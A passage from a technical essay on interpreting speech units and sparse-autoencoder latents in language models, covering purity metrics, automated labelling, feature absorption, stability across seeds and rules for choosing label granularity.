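| 50 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 5.2 |

The scale runs from 0 to 100. The match with speakers kept rising, so some of the additional clusters probably separate voices. Separating voices would not lower a purity score for phones.

The V-measure can still rise when clusters are split too finely. In the example with "s" and "z", it rises from 0.13 with two clusters to 0.26 with one cluster per frame, because the original clusters carried so little information about the phone. It also gives one number for the whole codebook, which can hide which concepts are badly spread.

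Sicherman and Adi also tried merging, as Petrov and colleagues had done for grammar. They started with 2,000 clusters and combined similar ones until 50, 100 or 200 remained. One version also favoured merging units that easily replace each other. To find these, they turned units into speech, encoded it again, and counted which units had changed into which. For HuBERT with 200 clusters, this version lowered the error from 7.49% to 6.07% on a test of telling sounds apart across speakers. The benefit was less consistent for CPC, where two of the three merging methods raised the error by several points with 50 clusters.

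Phone purity can also rise without more clusters. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) keeps the k-means prototypes but chooses states for whole segments of speech instead of frame by frame, and reports that this raised both phone purity and cluster purity. A rise in both scores is much better evidence of a closer match than a rise in phone purity alone.

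### How one phone spreads over many units

Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) measured the spread directly in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*. They counted how often each phone produced each unit and calculated the entropy of each phone's distribution over units. They used recordings of 630 American English speakers and two models with 640 units each. The average entropy was 3.97 bits for the English model, wav2vec 2.0, and 3.52 bits for the multilingual model, XLSR. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to using $2^H$ units equally often, so these averages correspond to about 16 and 11 units per phone.

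Those figures may overstate the spread. Both models have two codebooks and choose one unit from each for every frame. If the counts include both choices, even a phone that always produced the same pair would have an entropy of 1 bit. The wav2vec 2.0 average would then correspond to about eight units per codebook, which is still far from one unit per phone.

Vowels were more spread out than consonants, with an entropy of 4.28 bits against 3.78 in wav2vec 2.0. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to vowels varying with stress, dialect, speaker and neighbouring sounds. They didn't control for these factors, so we can't tell from the entropy how much of the spread comes from context.

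Sicherman and Adi tested how context affects HuBERT's units by rebuilding speech from stored snippets. With one snippet for each of the 100 units, transcripts of the rebuilt speech had a character error rate of 57%. The rate fell to 6% when the choice of snippet also depended on the units before and after. They suggest that the same phone gets different units in different contexts, but the experiment more directly shows that a single unit can stand for sounds that vary with context.

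*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) offers a possible reason. If a frame's activation includes a part for the neighbouring phone, at right angles to the part for the current one, then "t" after "a" and "t" after "s" have different activations. K-means uses the total distance between activations, so it can separate the two given enough clusters. Each resulting unit would be a composition of a phone and its context, like the "blue square" latent.

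Labrak (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, compared discrete speech units with phones at several codebook sizes and judged that, as the number of clusters grew, each phone corresponded to a more specific set of units rather than splitting across unrelated ones. If so, grouping a phone's units under one label could recover the phone.

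### Units that several phones share

Grouping works less well when phones share units. Abdullah and colleagues measured this sharing with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two phones that use the same units equally often and 1 for two with no units in common. In both models, the closest phone to "g" was "k", and the closest to "sh" was "ch". The divergence also correlated with the number of phonetic features, such as voicing, that differ between two phones (0.63 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.61 in XLSR). The correlation was stronger among vowels than among consonants.

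Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the units represent events smaller than a phone. A burst of noise, for instance, could belong to "t", "k" or the start of "ch". Labelling a unit that detects such bursts with its most common phone, say "t", would make it look like an impure detector of "t", when "burst of noise" might describe it precisely.

Errors in the expert labels also lower the scores, since a frame on the boundary between two phones could reasonably belong to either. Hsu and colleagues report that 8,976 units from a recogniser trained with transcripts had a PNMI of 0.809, while their best HuBERT clusters in the same comparison reached 0.704. The clusters' score looks considerably better against 0.809 than against the maximum of 1.

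### Reporting purity and spread together

Purity tends to rise as clusters are divided more finely, so a report on named states should also give how widely each concept is spread across clusters. In the four-cluster example, cluster A1 has a precision of 0.875 for "s" but a recall of only 0.56. Adding A2 and B1 raises recall to 0.96 and lowers precision to 0.60. The entropy of "s" over the clusters corresponds to 1.6 equally used clusters before the division and 3.0 after it. An auditor who saw only that phone purity had risen from 0.70 to 0.74 would not know that finding "s" now takes more clusters.

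Recent work on speech has begun to report more than a single score. The SpeechTokenizer paper, which describes a system that turns speech into discrete units, reported PNMI along with maps of which units go with which phones. "Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks" (2026) applies this approach to another speech system and adds entropy, families of related units, and the stability of units across sentences.

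These scores need adapting for a language model's latents. Phones form a short, closed list, and every frame has exactly one. But a token can start with S, be the word "short" and belong to a legal document at once, and nobody has a complete list of such concepts, so the total entropy in the PNMI formula has no obvious value. An auditor can still calculate PNMI for one concept at a time, with "present" and "absent" in place of the phones. Averages weighted by frequency are riskier because they hide failures on rare concepts.

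Speech clusters and SAE latents also differ in how many can apply at once. Each frame belongs to one cluster, so the fractions of a phone's frames in each cluster add up to 1, and dividing the phone's best cluster must lower that cluster's recall. Several latents can fire on the same token, so an SAE can gain a latent for "short" while its "starts with S" latent still fires on every S word. Because a wider SAE doesn't have to lower the best latent's recall, a drop is evidence that training has split or absorbed the concept.

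## What labels written from top examples leave out

Speech researchers can check a cluster against the phones in a transcript. A language model's latents have no such reference and are far more numerous, so another language model usually writes their labels from examples on which they fire. Practical tools still use this method. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI agent's latents just before the agent uses an external tool, for example to place a trade. A language model labels some of the latents by summarising their top examples. These labels let an auditor trace a warning to a named latent, but she also needs to know what they leave out.

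### How a language model writes and scores labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that several later projects adapted. It works as follows:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires.
2. Give a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. It writes a short description.
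3. Give the description to a scoring model, along with 100 snippets on which the latent fires and 100 random ones on which it doesn't.

In detection scoring, the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones the description refers to. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma-2-9B, the median scores were 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

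A description's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One latent's description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It specified the right kind of word, such as "is", but not the contexts in which that word activates the latent.

The choice of examples in step 2 also affects the quality of the label. The labelling model wrote a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, when it saw only the top examples of one latent. It wrote a broader description that included "buff" and "Buffy" when it saw examples from the whole range of strengths, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The top examples worked better for another latent, where they led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored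 0.54. The wider sample scored higher on average, and newer pipelines often use one. *DECODE* (2026), for example, takes five examples from each of four strength levels.

A high score is informative only if the scoring model couldn't have got it without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compares scores with those of rules that ignore the description, such as checking whether the ninth token has a mark. On ordinary stretches of text, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations of 49 latents at 0.331 on average. With shuffled descriptions the correlation was 0.013, so the real descriptions carried information. But scores were higher on the stored snippets for 44 of the 49 latents, and a further test linked the higher scores to how the snippets had been cropped.

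### Cases on which a general latent is silent

The labelling prompt contains only examples on which the latent fires. For the S latent that misses "short", the examples can't include "short", so the prompt contains no evidence of an exception. Adding examples with weaker firings doesn't help, because the latent doesn't fire on "short" at all.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a simple case to show what a score has to measure. A neuron fires on dogs and cats and nothing else. The correct label, "pet", has a precision of 1, but so does "animal", because every firing fits both. Recall separates them, since the neuron misses all the other animals. Recall alone would accept "dog", though, because the neuron fires on every dog. (The paper treats the neuron's firings as the truth and the label as the prediction, so it uses the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

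The random snippets in step 3 check recall only weakly. Suppose "short" occurs once in 10,000 tokens. A hundred snippets of 32 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, so there is about a 73% chance that "short" doesn't appear. If it does appear in one snippet, the label "starts with S" is wrong on one test item out of 200.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for missing cases more directly. They give a language model 15 examples on which a latent fires, ask for ten new texts like them, and measure the latent's sensitivity, the share of the new texts that activate it. They don't give the model a written description because in early trials adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They think the automatic descriptions were sometimes too general. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also avoids written descriptions,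 on the grounds that choices made in writing them influence the score.

For a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts that imitated their real examples, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Bad imitations don't seem to explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, which is consistent with absorption but could have other causes.

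These figures exclude 79% of the latents that Tian and colleagues sampled from this SAE, either because they fired too rarely or because they often did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The test can also miss small exceptions. If a latent fails to fire on 5% of a concept's cases, ten representative new texts will include none of those cases about 60% of the time. The new texts actually used imitate the latent's own examples, so they may be even less likely to include the exceptions.

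An auditor can check a label better by drawing the positive examples from the concept. For "starts with S", she can take a list of S words, put each into several sentences, and record which words fail to activate the latent. This measures the latent's recall and identifies the exceptions, so she can change the label to "starts with S, except 'short'" and add any other exceptions she finds. But as with probes, someone has to choose the concept first.

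*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selects latents by how well each one separates the two classes in a labelled dataset, then compares them with their automatic labels. Some of these labels turned out to be wrong. In a dataset about whether historical figures are male, one of the useful latents fires on references to women. Its automatic label is correct, but only the dataset shows that the latent helps to identify men by not firing.

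Labels can also miss cases that depend on neighbouring words or that are absent from the text used for labelling. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that fire on a noun but stop firing when an adjective modifies it, and suggests that automatic descriptions may capture them somewhat less well. *FADE* (2025) describes a Gemma Scope latent whose labels had gaps because the dataset left out concepts such as line breaks, so no method of sampling that dataset could have given the labelling model the relevant examples.

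### Siblings with the same label

The labelling model works on one latent at a time, so it isn't asked to distinguish a latent from its siblings. In the Gemma Scope SAE that split "starts with L" by case, the label "starts with L" would fit the examples of both latents, and testing it on random negatives would barely lower its score. Suppose tokens with a capital L make up 0.5% of the text, and a scorer tests this label for the lowercase latent on 100 tokens where the latent fires and 100 random tokens where it doesn't. On average, the label classifies 199.5 of the 200 tokens correctly. If the 100 negatives are instead tokens where the capital-L latent fires, the label gets all of them wrong and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

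Paulo and colleagues suggest this kind of test, with near-miss examples taken from latents that have similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish between similar latents. The near misses should be cases where the similar latent fires and the latent being labelled doesn't. If hardly any such cases exist, the two latents are nearly duplicates, and one label is enough for both.

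The labelling prompt can also include contrasting examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabels latents by giving a language model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. How well this distinguishes sibling latents depends on which non-activating documents are chosen. Random documents rule out very broad labels such as "English text", but they seldom show why one base64 latent fires and another doesn't.

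Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have a language model test and revise its own descriptions of latents. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, then runs them through the model that contains the latent and looks for failures. One latent's original label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised descriptions all added that the text was informal French.

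The overall results are harder to interpret. A revised description ranked first for about 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each latent had one original description and up to four revised ones, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The same scores also guided the revisions. The French example is good evidence that similar negatives can repair a label, but the win rates don't show how often they do.

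A label can also be a reasonable summary of a few examples but a poor guide to what else activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent with the published label "web development instructions". Texts written from that label didn't activate the latent at all, while texts about the Dart programming language did. Another latent had the published label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

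*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text descriptions with a structured language. The resulting labels were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent. This should help an auditor see whether two labels differ in content or only in wording, though the structure can't add a contrast that was missing from the examples.

### What a latent responds to and what it adds

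Near misses can improve an input-based label, which describes when a latent fires. An absorbing latent also needs an output-based label to describe what it adds. For example, the latent for "short" fires on that word, but its decoder also adds "starts with S".

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a latent that neither its top examples nor its effect on the model's output is enough to label. The latent fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the latent relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

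They compare the usual top-example labels with two output-based methods. Vocabulary projection takes a latent's decoder direction $v$ and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its activations into scores for the next token. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the latent promotes and suppresses. The other method, token change, fixes the latent at a high value on 32 prompts and measures which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

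Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate it more strongly on average. For the output test, the model being studied continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers strengthen either the latent or one of two random others. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

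Top-example labels did better on the input test and the output-based labels did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. In a manual comparison of 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, the input-based and vocabulary-projection labels had these relations:

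| Relation between the two labels | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They describe the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

For more than half of these latents, a single label would leave something out or be less general than the latent's effect. Absorption could explain the more general output labels, since an absorbing latent responds to a specific case and adds the general concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test for this, and a model could also link a specific input to a broad output for other reasons.

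Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma-2-9B write words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. Across the latents they tested, those with worse fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better descriptions of their effects. An auditor who discards latents with low fuzzing scores may therefore lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

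But the output-based methods could easily miss what the latent for "short" adds. It comes from layer 3, and vocabulary projection works worse in early layers. Strengthening the latent on a prompt like "I think" doesn't test spelling, because nothing in the prompt calls for it. Chanin and colleagues detected the letter because they used prompts that required it. So to test whether a latent adds some concept, an auditor needs a task where that concept affects the answer. Comparing the decoder direction with a probe for the concept takes less work, and can be used to choose which latents to test.

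The output test is also fairly easy to pass because the alternatives come from random latents. A description such as "adds a first letter" could pass the test for every letter latent. If the alternatives came from strengthening sibling latents instead, the test would show whether the description captures this latent's own effect.

Some latents need several input descriptions too. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each latent more than one description, to allow for latents that respond to unrelated things. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that one method of this type did consistently better than earlier single-description methods. That method sorts the strongest 1% of a latent's firings into five clusters by meaning and describes each cluster separately. This helps avoid forcing unrelated examples under one label, but it leaves out weak firings, including the partial absorption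 cases, and somebody has to decide which of the five descriptions mean the same thing.

### Labels after retraining

A label is less useful if it applies to only one training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once to maximize the average similarity of the encoder directions and once to do the same for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

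Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained from different seeds on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. The share was only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Leask and colleagues had found close matches for 94% of latents in same-sized SAEs, but their SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. The type of SAE makes a large difference. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained five seeds of each type with an L0 of about 60, and found these shares of latents with a match in another seed:

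| Model | Top-K | Batch Top-K | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5% | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.3% | 60.4% | 73.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 70.3% | 80.5% |

Latents that matter mainly at one unusual position, the first token of a text, can make the most influential latents look much less stable than the rest. Of the 50 latents with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions, only 5.5% were shared between Top-K SAEs. When the latents of the same SAEs were ranked without the first token of each text, the figure rose to 70%.

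A good description score doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had higher scores on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short pieces of longer words. If an auditor relied on the first latent and then retrained the SAE, the label would have no matching latent, even though the language model hadn't changed.

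A one-to-one match can also be too generous. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a graded match instead. They give each latent a weight, which is the average of its squared activation as a share of the total for its SAE. Each latent in one SAE then distributes its weight among the latents of the other, and each latent there has to receive exactly its own weight. If $h_j$ and $h_k$ list the activations of two latents over all the inputs, moving a unit of weight between them costs

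$$c_{jk} = 2 - 2\cos(h_j, h_k)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The method looks for the cheapest distribution, with an extra term that spreads the weights out a little.

In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, a pair of latents shared the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight was matched to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent was about 1.8 times as heavy, and the rest of its weight was matched to other latents. The shared top tokens would suggest the same label for both, but by this measure a label that fits the first could leave out nearly half of what the second does.

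The parent and child from the toy model of absorption show what a graded match can reveal. Suppose one training run has separate latents and another has full absorption. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Ignoring the spreading term, and before dividing by the totals, the weights move as follows:

| | Parent latent, with absorption (0.20) | Absorbing latent (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
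| Parent latent, without absorption (0.25) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Child latent, without absorption (0.05) | 0 | 0.05 |

A fifth of the parent latent's weight goes to the absorbing latent, equal to the share of its cases that the other parent latent misses. Pairing by direction would hide this. With the directions from the $\delta$ argument, the two parent latents have a similarity of 1 by decoder and 0.707 by encoder, and the two child latents have 0.707 by decoder and 1 by encoder. Both pairs just pass the threshold of 0.7 on their lower similarity, so the label "starts with S" would carry over to a latent that misses a fifth of its cases.

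Suvorikova and colleagues warn that a large transferred share doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the model's output. The share also depends on the texts, and in 91 of 120 tests it differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families. Two latents can fire on exactly the same inputs but have unrelated decoder directions, or have the same decoder direction but never fire together. After retraining, an auditor should therefore check the input-based and output-based labels separately.

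Weaker or rarer latents may need the most checking. In SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents, the group of latents that carried only 10% of the total weight accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds.

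## Choosing the level at which to attach labels

An auditor can test whether a label fits a latent without knowing how specific her labels should be. For example, three base64 latents can each have their own accurate label or share one. The choice would be easy if every network had a single list of basic features and a large enough SAE could find it, but researchers disagree about whether such a list exists. If it doesn't, the auditor needs another rule for deciding when two states deserve the same label.

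### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about unlimited dictionaries implied that SAEs would approach such a set as they grew. Some researchers hoped to use such a set for safety, by listing every feature of a model and checking each one. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, notes that an Anthropic team with a 34-million-latent SAE speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

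Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of latents. Their stitching experiments showed that small dictionaries aren't complete, and their meta-SAE showed that large ones aren't atomic. A middle size may not avoid both problems, since even the step from 768 to 1,536 latents added new content as well as latents that looked like combinations of old ones. Even at a fixed size, the set isn't unique, because SAEs trained from different seeds often share fewer than half of their latents.

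This is good evidence about SAEs but weaker evidence about networks, which could have canonical units that SAEs fail to find. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, though they acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right width. The advice is also hard to follow in an audit of many concepts, because each concept may be cleanest at a different width. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random SAEs can score close to fully trained ones on standard evaluations, so those scores don't help much with choosing a width.

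### Smith's doubts about a complete list

Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he questions the stronger assumption that they represent everything this way. He also questions monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand without studying the rest of the network. If both assumptions held, a large enough list of features would completely describe the model.

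Smith argues against single meanings, starting with ordinary words. "Dog" seems simple but covers many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the simpler concept. Other units may have no meaning in terms of inputs or outputs. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a reader can understand the counter only by understanding the loop. Smith also looked at latents that helped small Pythia models track whether a noun was singular or plural. The latents' top examples often suggested something more specific. The right level for a label may therefore depend on how the network uses the latent in a given context.

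Smith disputes the assumption that everything has a direction, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a deep search found better positions after that move than after the alternatives. The program stores the choice as a variable, but the reasons may exist only in the search as a whole.

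These arguments show that finding many interpretable directions doesn't imply that a complete list exists. They are mostly conceptual, so they don't show that any particular concept lacks a direction. A commenter asked how an experiment could distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but didn't fit into separate directions. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which every feature has one dimension.

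In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He also thinks that far fewer researchers now hold the view he was criticising, and that SAEs are most useful for exploration. An auditor can find a worrying representation with an incomplete list of features, but she would need a complete list to guarantee that a model has none.

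### Splitting as evidence about the network

According to Dorrell's analysis, the training objective discourages an SAE from learning a general latent alongside its special cases, whether or not the network itself has a hierarchy. So the lack of a general base64 latent in a large SAE doesn't show that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

His analysis also shows that an SAE can stably keep categories that exclude each other, such as "mammal" and "fish", if their directions are at right angles. If each category is absent on at least half of the inputs, they are stable at any angle. An SAE can therefore keep several concepts from one level of a hierarchy more easily than it can keep two levels, so the levels it keeps are weak evidence of the levels the network uses.

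The number of latents can also depend on the SAE's activation function, so an auditor would write one label or two for the same dimension depending on that choice. Some SAEs for Gemma 2 have pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions, each active on 10% to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative activations. Dorrell shows why in a simplified case with one dimension. An optimal SAE with non-negative activations uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and two otherwise.

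Dorrell's argument removes one reason for thinking that networks lack hierarchies, but it doesn't show that they have them. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. Evidence about a network has to come from experiments on it, such as the ablation showing that "short" shares a spelling direction with other S words.

### States that predict the same future

One explicit rule is to give two states the same label if they lead to the same predictions. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989 as part of computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in sequences. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, motivate it with a fictional encyclopedia described by Jorge Luis Borges, which sorts animals into groups such as stray dogs, animals that belong to the Emperor, and animals that resemble flies from a distance. They object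 that we learn nothing about animals from this scheme, when a good category should let us predict something.

To apply the idea, divide a sequence into a past and a future. Two pasts $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

The sequences ADE, BDE and CDF from the section on clones show how this works. Suppose all three are equally common and the model has just seen D. The possible pasts are A, B and C, and the auditor can group them in several ways:

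| Grouping of the pasts | Entropy of the groups, in bits | Information about the next letter, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| A with B, C alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A alone, B with C | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| All together | 0 | 0 |

Grouping A with B predicts as well as keeping all three states separate, and it needs less memory. This is the causal-state grouping. Its entropy, 0.92 bits, is called the statistical complexity, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the least information needed to reproduce the process.

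Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the simplest states with the greatest possible predictive power, and that they are unique. These states are close to the canonical set that SAEs failed to provide, but they are unique only after someone has chosen what to observe. Shalizi and Moore make this point about physics in *What Is a Macrostate?*. A physicist chooses variables such as pressure and volume, then refines the resulting states until they predict their own future as well as possible. The choice of variables is subjective, but once it is made, the system determines the coarsest refinement that predicts this well. Similarly, a robot that records only wall colours would need different states from one that also records sounds.

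With real data, the rule also needs a tolerance, because two estimated distributions are almost never equal. Suppose the auditor merges states whose predictions differ by at most 0.05. If three states assign the next symbol probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the middle one can merge with either neighbour, but the outer two can't merge with each other, so the definition no longer gives a unique grouping.

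### States with the same effect on an outcome

The name "causal state" can be misleading, because causal states are defined by what they predict. *Causal blankets* (2020) explains that unless the system is fully observed, causal states aren't guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a low barometer reading predicts rain and a high one doesn't, so the two readings belong to different predictive states, but moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather.

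Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed causal feature learning to group inputs by their effects. They start with an outcome $T$ and put two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the same class if

$$P(T \mid do(x)) = P(T \mid do(x'))$$

Here $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the input to $x$ instead of waiting for it to occur. If $T$ is rain, all positions of the needle belong to one class.

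They also prove that the causal classes are almost always unions of the classes that merely predict $T$. Two pasts with the same future also predict the same $T$, as long as $T$ is part of that future. So, except for a few unusual distributions, the causal rule merges at least as much as the predictive rule does, and often more.

An auditor can adapt the definition from inputs to latents. She switches on one latent at its usual strength, then another, and compares their effects on an outcome such as the model's answer to a question. She merges them if the effects match. This rule suits steering and safety questions about a specific behaviour. But two latents with the same effect on one outcome can differ on another, so merging them is safe only for the outcomes she has tested. Switching on a latent in an unusual context can also produce activations that the network would never reach by itself.

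### States whose merger shortens the description

The minimum-description-length principle prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs by imagining that one person sends a network's activations to another. The sender transmits the decoder once and then lists the active latents and their strengths for every token. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, the list takes at most about

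$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. The $\log_2 D$ term is the cost of identifying which latent is active. A wider dictionary may need fewer active latents, but it takes more bits to identify each one.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

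Description lengths are comparable only at the same reconstruction error. With the same formula, the smallest of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs needs about 584 bits per token and the largest about 1,035, but the smallest has more than twice the error of the largest. Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable before using the rule to choose a dictionary size.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths that all reached the same reconstruction error, and then compared the description lengths:

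| SAE | What its latents looked like | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with many latents active | Small fragments or points | Long, because it lists many strengths |
| Wide, with few latents active | Nearly whole digits | Long, because identifying each latent takes more bits |
| In between | Pen strokes that several digits share | Shortest |

This result is encouraging because the rule contains nothing about strokes. However, the judgement that strokes are the meaningful level came from looking at samples of the latents. The experiment shows that the rule can pick a sensible middle level, but digits are much simpler than language, so the rule may not do so for a language model.

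The rule also gives a test for composed latents. Let two features A and B each be present on 10% of inputs, and treat latents as simply on or off. The SAE can use one latent for A and one for B, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The cost of each latent is the entropy of how often it fires:

| Inputs with both features | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents | L0 with two latents | L0 with three latents |
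|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Sparsity favours the three latents in both rows. Description length favours them only when the features often occur together, so "blue square" would get its own latent only if blue things were unusually likely to be squares. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the three-latent solution undesirable feature splitting, though it matches the earlier definition of composition.

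Rare concepts are at a disadvantage here too. In GPT-2, a new decoder direction takes 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because they become negligible over a large dataset. In a smaller sample, a latent that saves 10 bits each time it fires would have to fire 538 times to offset them.

### States that people can tell apart

The last rule is to base the level on the people who will use the labels. Dictionaries often distinguish word senses so finely that two careful readers disagree about which one a sentence uses. OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, therefore grouped these fine senses until annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

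An auditor can test a set of labels by having two people label the same inputs and checking how often they agree. If they keep confusing two labels, the auditor should merge or rewrite them. This rule is useful because nobody can verify a distinction that annotators can't apply. But it tests only what people can perceive, and the network may depend on distinctions they don't notice. For example, before Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings, annotators would probably have failed to separate base64-encoded ASCII text from other base64 strings.

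A raw agreement rate can also overstate how well annotators agree when one label is rare. If one of two senses covers 90% of cases and both annotators choose at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time. An observed rate of 90% would then be only 44% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. If a label applies to one token in 10,000, two annotators who never used it would agree every time.

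### The rules applied to two cases

Take the latents "starts with S" and "short", and two clones of a grey corridor that lead to different places:

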